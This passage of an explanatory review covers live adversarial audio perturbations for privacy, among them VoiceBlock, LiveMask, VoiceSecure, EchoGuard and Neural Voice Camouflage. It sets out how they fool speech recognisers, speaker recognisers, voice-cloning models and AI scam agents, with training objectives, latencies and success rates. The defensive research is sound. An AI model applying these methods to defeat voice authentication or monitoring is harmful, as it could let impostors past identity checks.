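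V-Cloak has the same problem, although its title describes it as real-time. Deng and colleagues report a real-time factor of 0.011, so two seconds of speech take about 22 milliseconds to process. But by default the network takes in 41,641 samples and outputs 32,089. At 16,000 samples a second, it needs 2.6 seconds of audio to produce 2.0 seconds of altered speech, and the first sample in each piece is delayed by at least two seconds. This delay doesn't matter for voice messages, one of the uses Deng and colleagues intend.

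### What a streaming version would need

The obvious remedy is to use much shorter chunks, but computing time does not shrink in proportion to chunk length. *Designing Neural Synthesizers for Low-Latency Interaction* (Caspe, Shier and colleagues, 2025), which studies networks that transform live music, stresses that the real-time factor must stay below 1 at the chunk length actually used. If the codec generator still took 6.7 milliseconds for a 20-millisecond chunk, its real-time factor would rise from 0.0067 to about 0.34, which is fast enough. With 5-millisecond chunks, it would be 1.34, and the system would fall behind.

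A fifty-fold loss of this kind is realistic. *AudioCodex* (Pasini, Nistal et al., 2026) presents a codec designed for live use. It decodes whole ten-second clips more than 100 times faster than real time, but runs at only about twice real-time speed when it decodes step by step.

The times for the codec generator also come from workstation and data-centre graphics processors, and DAC is large. Its version for 16,000 samples a second has 74 million parameters, according to Luo, Trehan and colleagues (2026) in *Narrowband Voice Communication Using Streaming Neural Compression*. Their codec, TinyCall, runs in real time on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, but it has fewer than 0.8 million parameters and reproduces speech much less faithfully.

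Even with short chunks, a network whose layers look ahead has to wait for future audio. A convolutional layer that combines seven neighbouring steps normally uses three from the past, the present one and three from the future. With 20-millisecond steps, one such layer would wait 60 milliseconds, and the waits add up across layers. A causal layer avoids this wait by using only present and past steps. DAC's layers are not causal, and *A Streamable Neural Audio Codec with Residual Scalar-Vector Quantization for Real-Time Communication* (2025) classes it as non-streamable, unlike EnCodec, another neural codec. Switching codecs would mean retraining the generator, because a different encoder produces a different latent code.

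Caillon and Esling (2022), in *Streamable Neural Audio Synthesis With Non-Causal Convolutions*, compared two ways to make RAVE, a sound-transforming network, process audio as a stream. Training it normally and then adding delays until every layer had the future audio it needed kept the output identical to the original network's, but the latency was 653 milliseconds. Training with causal layers from the start cut the latency to 52 milliseconds but raised the error in reproducing speech by about an eighth, from 0.138 to 0.155. *RubatoCodec* (2026) reports that making its decoder causal also caused a modest loss, lowering PESQ, an automatic speech-quality score with a maximum of about 4.6, by roughly 0.1.

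The network also has to keep data from the previous chunk. At the edge of a recording, a convolutional layer has no neighbouring values to combine, so it normally fills the gap with zeros. If a device processes each chunk as a separate recording, every chunk starts as though silence had come before it, and the listener hears clicks at the joins. The device can avoid this by storing the last few values in each convolutional layer and using them in place of the zeros. In Caillon and Esling's tests, this took only about 180 kilobytes of extra memory. Other layers may also need changes. For example, some adjust their values by an average over the whole clip, which AudioCodex replaces with an average over the past.

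Another way to smooth the joins is to process overlapping chunks and fade from one to the next. This processes some audio twice, and it could weaken the perturbation. Halfway through the fade, the output is the average of two perturbations, so each has half its intended amplitude. If they are unrelated, together they have half the energy of either one alone.

Some codecs' decoders build the waveform from overlapping frames, so the end of one frame is incomplete until the next arrives. Luo and colleagues found that TinyCall, though fully causal, distorted speech at the boundaries between frames, so they made it wait for one more frame, or 20 milliseconds. Its PESQ score was 1.26 without the wait and 1.30 with it, compared with 1.32 when it processed whole recordings.

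A causal generator that works in 20-millisecond chunks, waits for one extra frame and takes 7 milliseconds to compute would delay speech by about 47 milliseconds. This would raise the delay on an internet call from 150 milliseconds to just under 200, which most callers would tolerate.

It is harder to estimate how much weaker the perturbation would be. The losses in these codecs are in sound quality, and a perturbation may depend more on the audio that comes next. For spoken commands, FAPG and UAPG give a rough range: FAPG, which uses the whole clip, had a success rate of 97.8%, and UAPG, which uses none of it, had 89.9%. A well-trained streaming generator should fall between the two, because it could match UAPG by ignoring its input. But UAPG's perturbation started at the same moment as each one-second clip, and a caller cannot control when a recogniser starts listening.

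The range is much wider for whole sentences, and Chiquier and colleagues' search, using only past speech, lost about nine-tenths of its effect on DeepSpeech. A streaming generator inside the caller's device would have an advantage over that search because it would receive each chunk before altering it. Neither FAPG nor the codec generator has been tested under these conditions, since both took in complete clips and attacked systems that give one answer per clip.

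## Can speech be altered inside the caller's device as it passes through?

A device that holds each chunk of speech before sending it can add a perturbation, remove frequencies, play a sound backwards or replace the voice altogether. A loudspeaker in the room can only add sound, and it would have to predict the voice almost exactly to cancel any part of it. Processing inside the device delays the call, and most callers would notice a delay of more than a few tens of milliseconds.

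### What a filter does to speech

The simplest way to alter the speech itself is a finite impulse response (FIR) filter. It calculates each output sample as a weighted sum of the current input sample and a limited number of earlier ones:

y[t] = h₀ · x[t] + h₁ · x[t−1] + … + h_K · x[t−K]

The weights, h₀ to h_K, are the filter's impulse response, which means that a single click going in produces those numbers as output and then silence. With two weights of 0.5, each output sample is the average of two neighbouring input samples. A low-pitched wave hardly changes from one sample to the next, so it passes through almost unchanged. A wave that switches between +1 and −1 at every sample averages to zero. Other weights turn other frequencies up or down.

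In terms of frequency, the filter multiplies the speech at each frequency, X(f), by a factor H(f). The perturbation is the difference between output and input:

δ(f) = (H(f) − 1) · X(f)

A filter multiplies each frequency in the speech by a factor, so it can't add hiss to a pause, and its changes get louder and quieter with the voice, which masks them. If no factor differs from 1 by more than ε, the perturbation has at most ε² times the energy of the speech. If ε is 0.5, the SNR is at least 6 dB. Noise added at 6 dB would be very loud, but a filter with the same SNR mostly changes the tone of the voice.

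### VoiceBlock: a new filter every 8 milliseconds

A fixed filter treats an "s" and an "o" alike. VoiceBlock, the system that O’Reilly and colleagues built to hide callers from speaker recognisers, uses a network to choose a new filter for every frame:

1. An encoder estimates the pitch and loudness of the frame and which speech sound it contains, and adds a summary of its frequencies. It also receives an embedding of the caller's voice, which the caller prepares once from less than a minute of recorded speech. This lets one network serve any caller.
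2. A recurrent network combines this description with its memory of earlier frames, and a small convolutional layer brings in the next five frames.
3. The network outputs one number for each frequency band. The program scales it to between 0 and 2 and then clips it to within ε of 1, where 1 leaves the band alone.
4. The program converts these numbers into an impulse response, filters the frame with it, and fades the result into the neighbouring frames.

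VoiceBlock needs 56 milliseconds of audio to process one frame, because the frame itself lasts 16 milliseconds and each of the five later frames adds 8 milliseconds of new audio. It can also run without the later frames, but O'Reilly and colleagues found that this weakened the attack.

Training balances two aims. One part of the loss penalises audible changes, and the other is

max(0, P − D(g(x), x) + κ)

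Here g(x) is the filtered speech and D is the distance between its embedding and that of the caller's ordinary speech. O'Reilly and colleagues set P so that, once D exceeds it, roughly a quarter of the other speakers in a database should match the filtered speech better than the caller does. The constant κ (kappa) adds a safety margin. Once D exceeds P by that margin, this part of the loss is zero and stops driving further distortion of the voice. Training took about 40 minutes on three consumer graphics cards.

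VoiceBlock does not need a graphics card during the call. Its streaming version processes four overlapping frames at a time, or 40 milliseconds of audio, on a single processor thread. The real-time factor was 0.20 on an Apple M1 and 0.26 on an older Intel laptop processor, so each group of frames takes 8 to 10 milliseconds to compute. The first frame in a group also has to wait 24 milliseconds for the other three, so the total delay is probably closer to 90 milliseconds than 56.

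O'Reilly and colleagues argue that a delay of 56 milliseconds is acceptable because networks typically add 25 milliseconds or less and good calls can tolerate 130. Their argument leaves out the delay from codecs and jitter buffers. An internet call that already has a delay of 150 milliseconds would have about 240 with VoiceBlock, which most people would still accept on a long-distance call but might notice on a local one.

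For the main test, O’Reilly and colleagues took four-second clips from VoxCeleb1, a collection of 1,251 speakers, none of whom appeared in the training data. Two recognisers had to identify the speaker in each clip, and VoiceBlock had been trained against only the first. The comparison included a looped universal perturbation, white noise with ten times the energy of the speech, and spectral gating, which deletes the weaker frequencies in every frame. The last column gives PESQ, an automatic sound-quality score.

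| Change to the speech | Correctly identified, first recogniser | Correctly identified, second recogniser | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 4.64 |
| VoiceBlock | 3% | 35% | 3.74 |
| Universal perturbation | 9% | 48% | 1.35 |
| Spectral gating | 2% | 3% | 1.11 |
| White noise | 16% | 0% | 1.03 |

Spectral gating and white noise hid the speaker from both recognisers but ruined the sound. VoiceBlock degraded the sound much less and hid the speaker almost completely from the recogniser it was trained against. It was far less reliable against the other recogniser, which included the caller among its ten best matches 66% of the time. An analyst willing to check ten candidates would therefore usually find the caller.

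The short clips may also make the filter look more effective than it would be on a longer call. A recogniser with several minutes of speech could pool many clips, which would help if the filter made it pick a different wrong speaker each time, but much less if it always picked the same one.

O'Reilly and colleagues recruited 20 people to rate sound quality from 0 to 100, but excluded four who failed a hearing check and nine who rated white noise above clean speech. The remaining seven rated VoiceBlock above every other method and close to the original recordings. The difference between VoiceBlock and clean speech was significant in one statistical test but not in another.

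Only seven listeners took part, and they judged quality, not whether a familiar voice was still recognisable. It probably would be, because a filter hardly affects pitch or rhythm. O'Reilly and colleagues accept that a human agent can still identify someone on a wiretap, and aim only to stop machines from doing so in bulk. VoiceBlock is also not designed to hide the words.

### LiveMask: one filter per voice

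*CLEARMASK* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) protects recordings from voice cloning, and its full version takes about a minute per recording. Its live mode, LiveMask, runs no network during the call. Instead, it prepares one filter for each speaker from 150 seconds of their speech and applies it to everything they say afterwards.

The filter has two parts. The first silences 16 narrow frequency bands, each about 23 Hz wide. The program chooses the bands whose removal most changes the mel-spectrogram, a frequency summary that cloning models use as input. This part needs no gradients from any cloning model, so it isn't tied to a particular one.

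The second part adds an artificial echo using the FIR formula above, where each weight sets the strength of a delayed reflection. The program starts from the measured echo of a real room, cuts it to 30 milliseconds, and adjusts it until three surrogate cloning models place the caller's voice close to that of a very different speaker. Wang and colleagues chose 30 milliseconds because listeners blend reflections that arrive within that time with the direct sound instead of hearing a separate echo.

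This filter is prepared before the call, like a universal perturbation. It acts on whatever speech is passing through it, so it perturbs a vowel differently from an "s" and always stays in sync with the speech, whereas a stored loop of noise can fall out of sync.

Wang and colleagues give the latency as about 30 milliseconds, but they took that figure from the length of the echo and did not time a live call. An ordinary echo uses only present and past samples, so the direct sound could leave at once and the reflections could follow. Removing the frequency bands could take longer than 30 milliseconds, because the bands come from an analysis of 2,048 samples at a time, which take 43 milliseconds to collect at 48,000 samples a second. A different filter design could avoid most of that wait.

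The computing load is easier to check. A 30-millisecond echo has 1,440 weights, and applying them to audio at 48,000 samples a second takes about 69 million multiplications per second. Wang and colleagues report 70 million operations, which a Raspberry Pi 4 can manage easily.

Wang and colleagues tested the filter by cloning voices from the altered speech with three openly available models that had not been used to prepare it. A speaker recogniser rejected at least 99.7% of the clones, compared with 4% to 11% when the speech was unprotected. Rejection rates were 63% to 79% with only the missing bands and 84% to 94% with only the echo. With the full filter, they were 98.8% for clones made by the commercial service ElevenLabs and 97.4% for those made by its competitor Play.ht. When 28 people compared clones with the real voices, they judged fewer than 2% of the clones made from protected speech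 to be similar.

The protected speech is less convincing. On STOI, an automatic intelligibility score with a maximum of 1, LiveMask scored 0.59, compared with 0.34 for AntiFake, the earlier cloning defence that adds noise. VoiceBlock scored 0.92, though on different recordings. Listeners gave LiveMask 3.77 out of 5, where 5 means they heard no noise, but this rating is weak evidence of how many words they would miss. Wang and colleagues also did not test whether friends would recognise the caller. By design, the echo makes cloning models mistake the voice for somebody else's, and it might have some of the same effect on people.

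### VoiceSecure: changes that people tend not to hear

Shahid and Roy designed VoiceSecure, a microphone module, to hide both a caller's identity and their words. It connects to a phone or computer through the audio jack or Bluetooth. *VoiceSecure* (Shahid, 2024) describes an earlier version and the findings about hearing that the design is based on.

VoiceSecure reverses short stretches of speech at random, because people can still follow the speech as long as the stretches stay in order. It also removes some unvoiced sounds (those made without vibrating the vocal cords, such as "s" and "f"), since listeners tend to fill such gaps without noticing. It deletes frequencies too faint to hear and adds closely spaced echoes.

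VoiceSecure shifts the caller's pitch and the resonances of the mouth and throat to disrupt speaker recognition. A lasting shift would make the caller sound like another person, so VoiceSecure applies the shifts in windows shorter than 50 milliseconds and leaves normal speech between them.

Each change has settings, such as the size of a pitch shift or how often it occurs. Shahid chose these settings with particle swarm optimisation, which tries many combinations at once and gradually moves them towards the best-scoring ones. The score combined the errors of a speaker recogniser and a speech recogniser with the intelligibility of the altered speech. This search needs no gradients and takes place before the call. The newer version tunes its changes during the call, using what the University of Maryland describes as reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.

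Shahid describes the 2024 module as real-time but gives no figure for its delay. Reversing a 40-millisecond piece of speech delays it by at least 40 milliseconds, however fast the processor, because the last sample has to come out first. The prototype applied its changes frame by frame in Python on a Raspberry Pi 3. A Bluetooth connection would add some delay.

*USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (Shahid and Roy, 2025) reports a word error rate of 52%, a speaker mismatch rate of 33% and an intelligibility score of 72% for the newer version. The mismatch rate is the share of altered recordings that a recogniser attributes to a different speaker. The recogniser still linked about two-thirds of the recordings to the caller, which is weak protection for anyone mainly concerned about being identified.

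An error rate of 52% would garble many sentences, but an eavesdropper searching for a name or a topic could still find it among the correctly transcribed words. Shahid and Roy recommend reproducing the figure by running DeepSpeech on LibriSpeech audiobooks. A newer recogniser might well make fewer mistakes.

VoiceSecure hid the speaker and the words better than the McAdams method, an older way of disguising a voice by moving its resonances. Its speech was also 12% more intelligible than that of VoiceMask, another older method. A user study found that the altered speech still sounded clear. In Maryland Today's *New AI Tool Fights Back Against Online Speech Eavesdropping*, Roy said that a mother should still be able to recognise her son on a call. Keeping a voice recognisable is harder than keeping it clear, and intelligibility scores do not measure whether listeners can recognise the speaker.

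Because VoiceSecure sits outside the laptop, it also protects against malicious software that could record the caller before a program such as VoiceBlock filters the speech. EchoMask, a physical structure presented in *Before the Mic* (2026), acts even earlier, changing the sound waves before they reach any microphone. Its tests included five speaker recognisers and microphones from eight manufacturers.

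### EchoGuard: making an automated scammer mishear

Someone who answers a scam call does not yet know whether the caller is a machine, so they need to alter their voice in a way that a genuine caller would tolerate. Freddie Grabovski, Gilad Gressel and Yisroel Mirsky designed ASRJam for this situation, as Claburn reported for *The Register* in June 2025. ASRJam runs on that person's device, and its algorithm, EchoGuard, alters their voice so that the scammer's speech recogniser gets the words wrong.

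EchoGuard combines three effects that resemble ordinary acoustics. It changes the reflections as if the person were in a different room, imitates a microphone that keeps shifting position, and slightly shortens some sounds. Grabovski and colleagues call the perturbation universal because the method needs no output from the scammer's recogniser and does not depend on which one the scammer uses.

Grabovski and colleagues tested EchoGuard on three speech collections and six recognisers: DeepSpeech, Wav2Vec 2.0, Vosk, Whisper, SpeechBrain and IBM Watson. It beat three earlier jamming methods on every recogniser except SpeechBrain, where it was slightly behind. Whisper was the hardest to mislead, and EchoGuard seriously corrupted only 14% of its transcripts on LibriSpeech. The researchers think Whisper copes better because its developers trained it on a very large collection that included a lot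 of noisy speech.

The EchoGuard paper argues that occasional transcription errors could still disrupt a scam, because one misheard detail can mislead the language model behind the voice. If each reply had an independent 14% chance of corruption, there would be a 78% chance of at least one bad transcript in ten replies. But the scam agent can ask the person to repeat themselves, and on the same assumption only about 2% of replies would be corrupted both times. EchoGuard would probably stop fewer Whisper-based scams than it made slower and more awkward.

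All six target systems turn speech into text. These results may not apply to an agent built on a model that takes in audio directly, because such an agent has no separate transcript to corrupt.

Grabovski and colleagues say that EchoGuard gave listeners the best balance of clarity and pleasantness in a survey, but Claburn notes that they did not say how many people took part. He reports that the system works in real time and gives no delay. The echo itself does not have to hold back any speech, for the same reason that LiveMask's does not.

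### Replacing the voice instead

All of these designs try to keep the caller's voice recognisable to people. Streaming voice anonymisation instead generates the same words in another voice. Quamer, Tseng and colleagues (2026) describe a recent system of this kind in *TVTSYN*.

TVTSyn's encoder turns every 20 milliseconds of speech into 512 numbers, compresses these to eight, and replaces those eight with the closest of 4,096 stored entries. An entry can represent a speech sound but can hold little detail about a particular voice. A decoder then generates new audio from the entries and a description of the replacement voice.

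Earlier streaming systems used one fixed description of the replacement voice. Real voices vary from sound to sound, so TVTSyn adjusts the description at every step. Without this adjustment, TVTSyn's listener rating, as predicted by a model, fell from 3.91 to about 3.4 out of 5.

Quamer and colleagues timed the system with two chunk lengths:

| Processor | Chunk | Real-time factor | Reported delay |
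|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 60 ms | 0.31 | 79 ms |
| GPU | 100 ms | 0.20 | 120 ms |
| CPU | 60 ms | 1.20 | 132 ms |
| CPU | 100 ms | 0.86 | 186 ms |

Each delay is the length of the chunk plus the time taken to process it. With 60-millisecond chunks, the CPU takes 72 milliseconds to process each chunk, so it falls 12 milliseconds further behind with every one. The 132-millisecond delay therefore applies only to the first chunk, and after a minute of speech the output would be about 12 seconds late. Quamer and colleagues describe both 60-millisecond settings as comfortably within real-time bounds, but only the GPU setting is.

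With 100-millisecond chunks, the CPU keeps up but adds a 186-millisecond delay. That would more than double the delay on a call that already has 150 milliseconds of it. The computer had two server processors, so a phone running the same software would probably be slower.

The reported delays may not include time spent waiting for future speech. Quamer and colleagues describe an encoder that can use up to four future steps, or about 80 milliseconds of speech that has not yet arrived, but they also state that the system runs without look-ahead. If it waited for all four steps, the shortest GPU delay would be close to 160 milliseconds. If it used only the future steps already inside the current chunk, the reported delay would be correct, but the last step in every chunk would have no future context.

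Quamer and colleagues measured privacy by the equal error rate, which is a speaker recogniser's error rate when it is set to make false matches and false rejections equally often. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing. TVTSyn raised the rate to 47.6% for an eavesdropper who knew how the system worked but had not adapted the recogniser to it. When the eavesdropper retrained the recogniser on anonymised speech, the rate fell to 14.6%.

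The best offline anonymiser in the comparison kept the rate at 48.3% against a retrained recogniser. It could use whole recordings, but offline systems can also draw on a wider variety of invented voices than TVTSyn, which had only 28. The gap between the two systems therefore cannot be attributed to live operation alone.

Twenty listeners rated the quality of the new speech at 3.82 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the original recordings. They judged it closer to the replacement speaker than to the original in 74% of comparisons. Machines can still transcribe the words easily, with a word error rate of 5.35%. TVTSyn also deliberately suppresses emotion, because Quamer and colleagues consider it one of the traits that could identify a speaker.

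### When the caller has to sound like themselves

For a call to family, a colleague or a doctor, replacing the voice is usually the wrong choice. O'Reilly and colleagues give the example of a therapist, who may learn a lot from the nuances of a patient's voice. VoiceBlock suits such a call best if the patient wants to avoid automatic identification and doesn't mind a machine transcribing the conversation. It runs on an ordinary laptop and has the best listening results of the designs that keep the voice, though those results come from seven people.

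There is much stronger evidence that LiveMask protects against cloning, but the caller should first check with somebody they know that their speech is still clear and familiar. Anonymisation would also thwart a cloner, who would copy the replacement voice instead of the caller's own. But anonymisation is better suited to a tip-off to a journalist or a call to a helpline, where the listener doesn't know the caller's voice and doesn't need to.

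Hiding the words while keeping the voice is harder. VoiceSecure leaves about half the words in DeepSpeech's transcript, and EchoGuard has only a modest effect on Whisper. AudioShield worked against more recognisers, including Whisper, but is too slow for a normal conversation.

A caller would also need an easy way to turn the protection off. VoiceBlock hides the caller from speaker recognisers in general, including a bank's voice check, so the bank might well fail to verify a real customer while the filter is running.

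## Can a system perturb words that have not been spoken yet?

A filter inside the caller's device delays the call because it has to receive speech before altering it. A predictive perturbation avoids that delay because the system computes it for upcoming speech, using speech already received, and adds it as the new speech arrives. The method also suits a loudspeaker in the room, which cannot delay the speech it perturbs.

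A system can perturb words that have not been spoken yet by predicting which noise will most disrupt speech recognition. It doesn't have to predict the voice sample by sample, which no system can do half a second ahead. Some prediction is needed because a perturbation computed for one stretch of speech loses most of its effect on DeepSpeech when it is played over the next.

### Forecasting the perturbation instead of the sound

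Suppose a caller has just said "see you on", and the next word has a 50% chance of being "Monday", a 30% chance of being "Friday" and a 20% chance of being "Sunday". One noise raises the recogniser's loss by 10 if the word is "Monday" and by 1 if it is "Friday" or "Sunday". A second noise raises the loss by 7 whichever word is spoken. A system that attacked only the most likely word would choose the first noise, which raises the loss by 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 on average. The second noise does better on average, and the system can choose it without knowing which day the caller will name. Chiquier and colleagues compare this to hedging a bet.

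More generally, the best predictive perturbation is

δ(past) = the δ that maximises the average of L(future + δ, y), over all the speech that could follow that past

A universal perturbation maximises the same average over all speech. Hearing the preceding speech helps because it narrows the range of possible continuations. A voice keeps roughly the same pitch and resonances from one second to the next, and a word that has begun has a limited number of possible endings.

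Gong and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of recordings. The best perturbation pushes the second half of the recording up in one group and down in the other. Before a recording starts, an attacker can only guess the direction. After the first half, the attacker knows which group the recording belongs to, and so which way to push, but still doesn't know exactly what the second half will contain.

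### Learning from an offline search

In 2019, Gong and colleagues tried prediction on a classifier that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "stop" and "left". Their attacker can send the classifier recordings and see its confidence scores, but knows nothing about its internals. The perturbation is five bursts of noise, each a hundredth of a second long, and the generator controls only their timing. Gong and colleagues chose a few loud bursts because they thought a faint, continuous perturbation would pose no threat when played through the air.

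In the first of two training stages, an offline search found good burst times for more than 20,000 complete recordings. It used differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidate solutions into new ones and keeps the best. Each candidate was a set of five burst times, and the best were those that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the correct word. With ten candidates and 75 rounds, the search called the classifier about 750 times per recording, or about 15 million times in total.

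In the second stage, a network learned to reproduce the search's answers from incomplete recordings, an approach called imitation learning. After every 10 milliseconds of audio, the network updates its memory of the word so far and revises all five burst times. If one of those times has arrived or passed, the device emits the burst at once. Gong and colleagues preferred imitation learning to learning by trial and reward because an attacker finds out whether the attack worked only when the word is over, and that result gives little guidance about any single burst.

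The network changed the classifier's answer in up to 43.5% of attempts, compared with 90.5% for the offline search and much less for random noise. The 43.5% and 90.5% figures are for bursts at the greatest amplitude the audio format allows. On recordings that were not used to train either the network or the classifier, the network's success rate was almost as high, at 42.2%. At most amplitudes, its success rate was 30% to 50% of the search's. Even the quieter bursts were audible, although Gong and colleagues think people would mistake them for the buzz of an ordinary loudspeaker.

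Most of the shortfall seems to come from the network imitating the search poorly, and much less from its inability to hear future audio. On average, the network emitted a burst 0.1135 seconds away from the time the search had chosen. When Gong and colleagues let it hear the whole recording before deciding, the average error was still 0.1091 seconds. One reason for the poor imitation is that the search is partly random, so two runs on the same recording can settle on different times and the network has no single right answer to copy.

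That is encouraging for prediction, but a set of ten commands is an easy case. The opening "st" is enough to identify "stop", whereas the start of a sentence can continue in thousands of ways.

### Neural Voice Camouflage

Chiquier and colleagues dropped the offline search and trained a network directly against a speech recogniser. Their system, Neural Voice Camouflage, is meant to protect people talking in a room from eavesdropping by machine. Training uses recordings of complete sentences, so the program has the future speech even though it gives the network only the past. It adds the network's output to the speech that came next, runs DeepSpeech on the sum, and works back from the loss to the network's weights, θ:

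maximise over θ: the average of L(x_future + G(x_past; θ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

This resembles training a single-pass generator, except that the generator never receives the speech it will alter. In a large speech collection, roughly the same past is followed by many different continuations, so the network learns to produce noise that works against most of them.

During use, the network takes in the last two seconds of speech and outputs half a second of perturbation, aimed half a second ahead. The computation takes 14 milliseconds, a real-time factor of 0.028, which leaves more than 480 milliseconds to get the sound out of the loudspeaker. Ten steps of PGD took over 200 times as long in the same study.

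The predictive attack raised DeepSpeech's word error rate from 11.3% on clean speech to 80.2%. This increase of about 69 percentage points was roughly three-quarters of the increase from PGD with the complete recording, and more than seven times the increase from PGD computed on past speech. People who transcribed the altered speech made only about 4% more errors.

This is the best evidence that a system can do serious damage to a transcript without hearing the words first. It is less clear what information the network uses from the audio it has already heard. The perturbations did much less damage when Chiquier and colleagues swapped them between speakers, but the swap changed both the voice and the words. A network that only recognised the type of voice and chose noise to suit it might show a similar drop without predicting anything about the next half-second.

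### Prediction against voice cloning

Predicting a perturbation should be easier when the aim is to block voice cloning, because a speaker's identity is present throughout the recording and depends little on the next word. *VSMask* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adapted the design of Neural Voice Camouflage to protect live speech from cloning.

A cloning model contains a speaker encoder, E, which turns a sample of speech into an embedding of the voice. VSMask trains its network to lower

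‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖² − λ · ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖²

where x is the caller's speech and y is a recording of somebody else, of the opposite sex in the main tests. The first term pulls the embedding towards the other person and the second pushes it away from the caller. Wang and colleagues found that the push alone was not enough, since the clones became noisy but still sounded like the caller.

The network takes in 1.25 seconds of speech and produces 0.4 seconds of perturbation that starts 0.4 seconds after the input ends. If the caller begins talking at time zero, the first input is complete at 1.25 seconds and its perturbation covers the speech from 1.65 to 2.05 seconds. The window then moves forward 0.4 seconds and the process repeats.

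This leaves the first 1.65 seconds of the call unprotected, and some cloning models need only a very short sample. VSMask covers the gap with a universal perturbation of the same length, optimised in advance with PGD on clips of the caller's speech. The perturbation starts as soon as the device detects speech.

VSMask also varies the perturbation's permitted loudness by frequency. Human hearing is most sensitive between about 1.6 and 4 kHz, so VSMask lowers the limit by 15% in that range and raises it by 15% at lower frequencies. Confining the whole perturbation to the low frequencies would have made it even less audible, but this did not protect the voice well enough.

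The network takes about 13 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and converting the audio to a mel-spectrogram and back takes about 200. Together they fit easily into the 0.4-second gap, so the perturbation is ready before the speech arrives and the call is not delayed.

In the main test, Wang and colleagues made 100 clones of each of 60 speakers with a cloning model called AdaIN-VC and counted how many passed a speaker recogniser. The ranges cover the different combinations of male and female voices:

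| Protection | Amplitude limit | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 86–93% |
| Random noise | 0.15 | 82–89% |
| Universal perturbation, looped | 0.12 | 9–13% |
| VSMask | 0.10 | 0% |
| Offline PGD, 1,500 steps | 0.10 | 0% |

Offline PGD took about 20 times as long as the speech lasted. VSMask matched its acceptance rate, but the recogniser's similarity scores were slightly lower for PGD, so the offline search probably keeps a small advantage that this test was too easy to reveal. The loop stopped about nine tenths of the clones without any prediction. Adding prediction mainly stopped the rest, with a lower limit on loudness.

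Twenty-five people also listened to the results. They rated the noise in the protected speech acceptable or better over 90% of the time, and more than three-quarters of their answers described the clones made from it as definitely a different voice. However, the speaker recogniser accepted the caller's own protected speech only 68.5% of the time, compared with 98.8% before protection, and the intelligibility score fell from 1 to 0.84.

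VSMask also needs more preparation for a new caller than Neural Voice Camouflage does. Wang and colleagues train a separate network for each speaker, which takes just under five minutes on a workstation graphics card and requires some clean recordings. They also assume full access to the cloning model. *SafeSpeech* needs much less preparation. It computes one perturbation from a sample of the speaker's earlier speech and then plays it continuously. This is closer to a loop made for one speaker than to a forecast, because the perturbation does not follow what the speaker is saying.

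### Semantic Gambit: predicting the next words

Both networks predict from sound alone. Xie, Cullen and colleagues added a forecast of the words. Their attack, Semantic Gambit, works in three stages:

1. Wav2Vec 2.0, which is also the target system, transcribes the speech heard so far.
2. Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, continues the transcript by up to 15 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is about as much as a reader gets through in three seconds.
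3. A generator receives the audio, the partial transcript and the forecast, and outputs three seconds of perturbation.

The generator splits both texts into letters and labels each item as sound, heard text or forecast text. Two layers then let every item influence every other, so the network can relate a letter to the sound around it. Four more layers condense everything into 16 lists of numbers, regardless of the input's length, and a decoder expands these into a waveform.

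Xie and colleagues trained the generator on 28,539 clips from audiobooks, again by adding its output to the speech that followed and raising the recogniser's loss. The language model stayed fixed. Training took 15.5 hours on an A100 for each combination of settings. At the end, the program uses the energy of the coming speech to scale the perturbation to an SNR of 20 dB. A live system could not measure that energy in advance, but estimating it from past speech would typically shift the SNR by only 1.3 dB.

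Semantic Gambit achieved the most impressive result, raising the word error rate on Wav2Vec 2.0 from about 2% to 35.6% in a setting with one second of speech before the attack and no delay for computing. A reimplementation of the 2022 network behind Neural Voice Camouflage reached 12.2%.

To find the source of the difference, Xie and colleagues also trained their generator with both texts blanked out. This audio-only version reached 15.2%, so about 3 points of the 23-point lead over the 2022 network came from the newer generator and about 20 from the text.

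### What remains after the delay

The zero-delay figure is for an attack that nobody could carry out with this system, because its three stages run one after another and take 564 to 729 milliseconds, nearly all of it in the language model. The caller keeps talking during that time, and the perturbation has to skip that speech.

With one second of initial speech and a half-second delay, Semantic Gambit's error rate falls to 16.3%, below the 19.6% of the audio-only version. The system as built is slightly too slow to meet even this delay. Xie and colleagues tested only one delay it could meet, one second, at which its error rate was 18.9%, about half the zero-delay result.

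At that delay it still beat the audio-only version, which reached 14.5%. But comparing the two at equal delay favours Semantic Gambit, because the audio-only version doesn't have to wait for a language model. Its generator takes about 3 milliseconds, so the zero-delay results are a fair approximation of what it could do live. A universal perturbation needs no computing at all. The table compares what each could achieve in practice, with the zero-delay results for Semantic Gambit alongside:

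| Speech heard first | Semantic Gambit, no delay | Semantic Gambit, 1 s delay | Audio only, no delay | Universal, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 35.6% | 18.9% | 15.2% | 17.4% |
| 2 s | 32.7% | 19.0% | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| 3 s | 22.7% | 11.3% | 14.8% | 13.1% |
| 4 s | 20.6% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 10.1% |
| Average | 27.9% | 17.0% | 15.6% | 13.8% |

With a realistic delay, Semantic Gambit beats the audio-only version in two of the four comparisons and loses the other two. Its average lead shrinks from 12.3 points to 1.4. These two averages are not exactly comparable, because recordings have to be longer to fit in the delay, but the language model's forecast clearly helps much less once the system has to wait for it.

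Small differences in these results may not mean much. Xie and colleagues trained a separate network for every setting, with one fixed random seed, and the error rates vary erratically. After one second of speech, for example, Semantic Gambit did better with a one-second delay than with half a second, although the longer delay gives it no extra information. The published confidence intervals reflect the choice of test sentences and would not capture random variation in training. That variation could easily explain the audio-only version's lead at half a second.

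The comparison of generators also suggests that the results are unstable. Xie and colleagues tested four designs, all of which received the text. The one they adopted was the best at every zero-delay setting, but at only one of the eight settings with a delay. A design chosen for realistic delays might do somewhat better, or the ranking might change again with another random seed.

Besides using a smaller or faster language model, a designer could run the stages in parallel. A forecast covers about three seconds of speech, so it would still be partly useful 700 milliseconds later. The device could give the generator that older forecast and the newest audio while it starts on the next forecast. The generator would need training on mismatched inputs, and it is unknown how much of the zero-delay advantage would remain.

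### More speech, weaker attack

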